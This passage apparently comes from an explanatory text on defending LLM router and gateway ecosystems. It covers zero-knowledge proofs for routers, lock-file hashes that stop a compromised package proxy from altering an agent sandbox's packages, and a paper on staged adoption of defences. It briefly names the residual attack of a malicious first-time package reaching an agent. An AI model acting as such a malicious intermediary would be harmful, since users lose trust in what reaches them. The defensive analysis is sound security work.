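A signature also can't show whether a router chose the right model. *VeriRouter* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a router prove, without revealing its private data, that it followed agreed rules for choosing a model and rewriting a request, but the router still reads the prompt.

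Sandboxes can already get similar protection for packages. A project's lock file can list a hash for every package the project uses, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. A compromised package proxy then can't alter those packages, as long as the lock file didn't come through the proxy. It can still supply a malicious version of a package the agent adds for the first time.

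*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that such defences have to suit the interests of users, router operators and providers, and proposes introducing them in stages that each bring an immediate benefit. The paper presents a prototype that works with LiteLLM. Signed responses are hard to introduce this way because the provider has to do the work, while the benefit goes mainly to customers who reach it through someone else's gateway.
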